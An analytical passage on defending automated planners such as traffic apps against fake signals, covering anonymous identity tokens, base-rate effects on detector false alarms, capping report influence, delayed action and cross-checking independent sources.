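Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a method for websites that needs no new biometric data. It uses the digital identity wallets that EU countries have to offer by December 2026:

1. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a state identity credential.
2. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them.
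3. The person's browser spends one token to open a session on a website.
4. The website checks the signature and rejects any token it has already seen.

The website learns that someone vouches for the visitor, but not who. The issuer can't recognize its tokens later, even with the website's help. If a state ran the issuer, though, it could find out who had obtained tokens and how often. If a traffic app adopted the method, a daily trip between the same home and workplace could still identify a driver without a name.

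The limit of *k* tokens is also loose, because an issuer would set it well above what ordinary browsing requires. If *k* were 20, one person could match twenty honest drivers who each used one token. Current wallets let people create new pseudonyms, each with its own *k* tokens, so the limit applies to each pseudonym rather than each person.

None of these methods prevents people from lending or renting out their proofs. Weckert's friends lent him phones and accounts for the handcart in Berlin, and they could have lent him their tokens too, though finding up to 99 willing people would have been harder than finding 99 phones. Even a proof used by its owner shows only that a person is involved, not that the person's car is stuck in traffic.

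### Why most alarms can be false

A system can also look for fakes among the devices it has already accepted. Suppose 1,000 of a million devices are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the honest devices. It flags 950 fakes and 9,990 honest devices, so only 8.7% of the flagged devices are fake.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that the false alarm rate is what limits such detectors. With the same million devices, catching every fake would hardly help, while fewer false alarms would help a lot:

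| Fakes caught | Honest devices flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged devices that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 48.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | about 1,050 | 90.5% |

The harm from these false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Banning all 10,940 flagged devices would punish more than ten honest users for every fake. Ignoring their speed reports would remove 95% of the fake reports and only 1% of the honest ones, a loss that would make little difference on a busy road. It could still do harm if the flagged honest devices are mostly on quiet roads or belong to people with unusual phones.

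The share of fakes also varies from place to place. In the simulated attacks on Ingolstadt, fake cars were 76% of the app's users on the target roads, so 99.7% of the devices the same detector flagged there would be fake. But the operator would have to know which roads were under attack, and real jams are far more common than fake ones.

### Limiting the damage

Designers can also reduce the harm from undetected false signals, for example by limiting how far any single report can move the planner's estimate.

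Suppose twenty honest drivers report 50 km/h and ten fakes report 5 km/h. The plain mean is 35. Suppose the app instead treats any report more than 15 km/h below its last estimate as 15 below. If that estimate was 50, each fake counts as 35 and the mean is 45. If the fakes continue, the estimate settles at 42.5. A majority of fakes could still drag the estimate down, but only over several updates.

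The limit delays reports of real jams. If all thirty drivers slow to 5 km/h, the app shows 35 at the first update, 20 at the second and 5 at the third. With updates every five minutes, the app shows the correct speed ten minutes late, and it keeps sending drivers into the jam until then.

In Lu and Zhang's forecasting tests, taking a median worked well against one false article but often failed against five, which is some evidence for limits of this kind.

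Another protection is to wait before doing something that is hard to undo. Let *q* be the chance that a signal is false. Waiting is better if

*q* × harm from acting on a false signal > (1 − *q*) × harm from delay when it is true

This assumes that waiting will reveal whether a device is fake. For the flagged devices, *q* is 91.3%, so an immediate ban is worthwhile only if wrongly banning an honest device does less than about a tenth of the harm of leaving a fake active until the next check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

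In Wang and Saxena's trading simulation, freezing the agents' orders for ten minutes prevented most of the price fall after a false headline. But if the headline is true, the freeze stops the agents' owners from selling while other traders still can. A self-driving car has even less time to wait. At 50 km/h, it travels 14 meters in the second it waits for another reading, which leaves it less room to stop. It could brake gently at once and brake hard only if the next reading confirms the obstacle.

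A planner can also check a signal against a second source, which works as long as the two sources fail independently. Suppose each source raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm at once in only 0.01% of quiet periods. But if they share a supplier whose faults cause false alarms in both sources in 0.5% of quiet periods, simultaneous false alarms are at least fifty times as common.

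The table compares four rules for independent sources. The last two columns show how many sources an attacker has to falsify.

| The planner acts if | Real events it acts on | False alarms | To invent an event | To hide a real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only source reports an event | 95% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two does | 99.75% | 1.99% | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two do | 90.25% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
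| At least two of three do | 99.3% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

Requiring two sources to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but raises the share of real events that the planner misses from 5% to almost 10%. It also makes a real event easier to hide, because an attacker can do so by silencing either source. With a majority vote among three sources, the planner misses fewer real events and raises far fewer false alarms than with one source.

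Comparing independent sources has exposed fabricated signals. Webcams in Odesa showed two warships in port while AIS ship-tracking data showed them sailing toward Crimea. Whoever faked the tracks would have had to falsify the video separately. Authenticating satellite signals makes a single source harder to fake but doesn't provide a second one to check it against.

Finding three independent sources is often the hardest part. A city street may have phones, a camera and a sensor in the road, but on a rural road at night the only source may be one phone. If that phone correctly reports a jam, an app that waits for confirmation will send the next driver into it.
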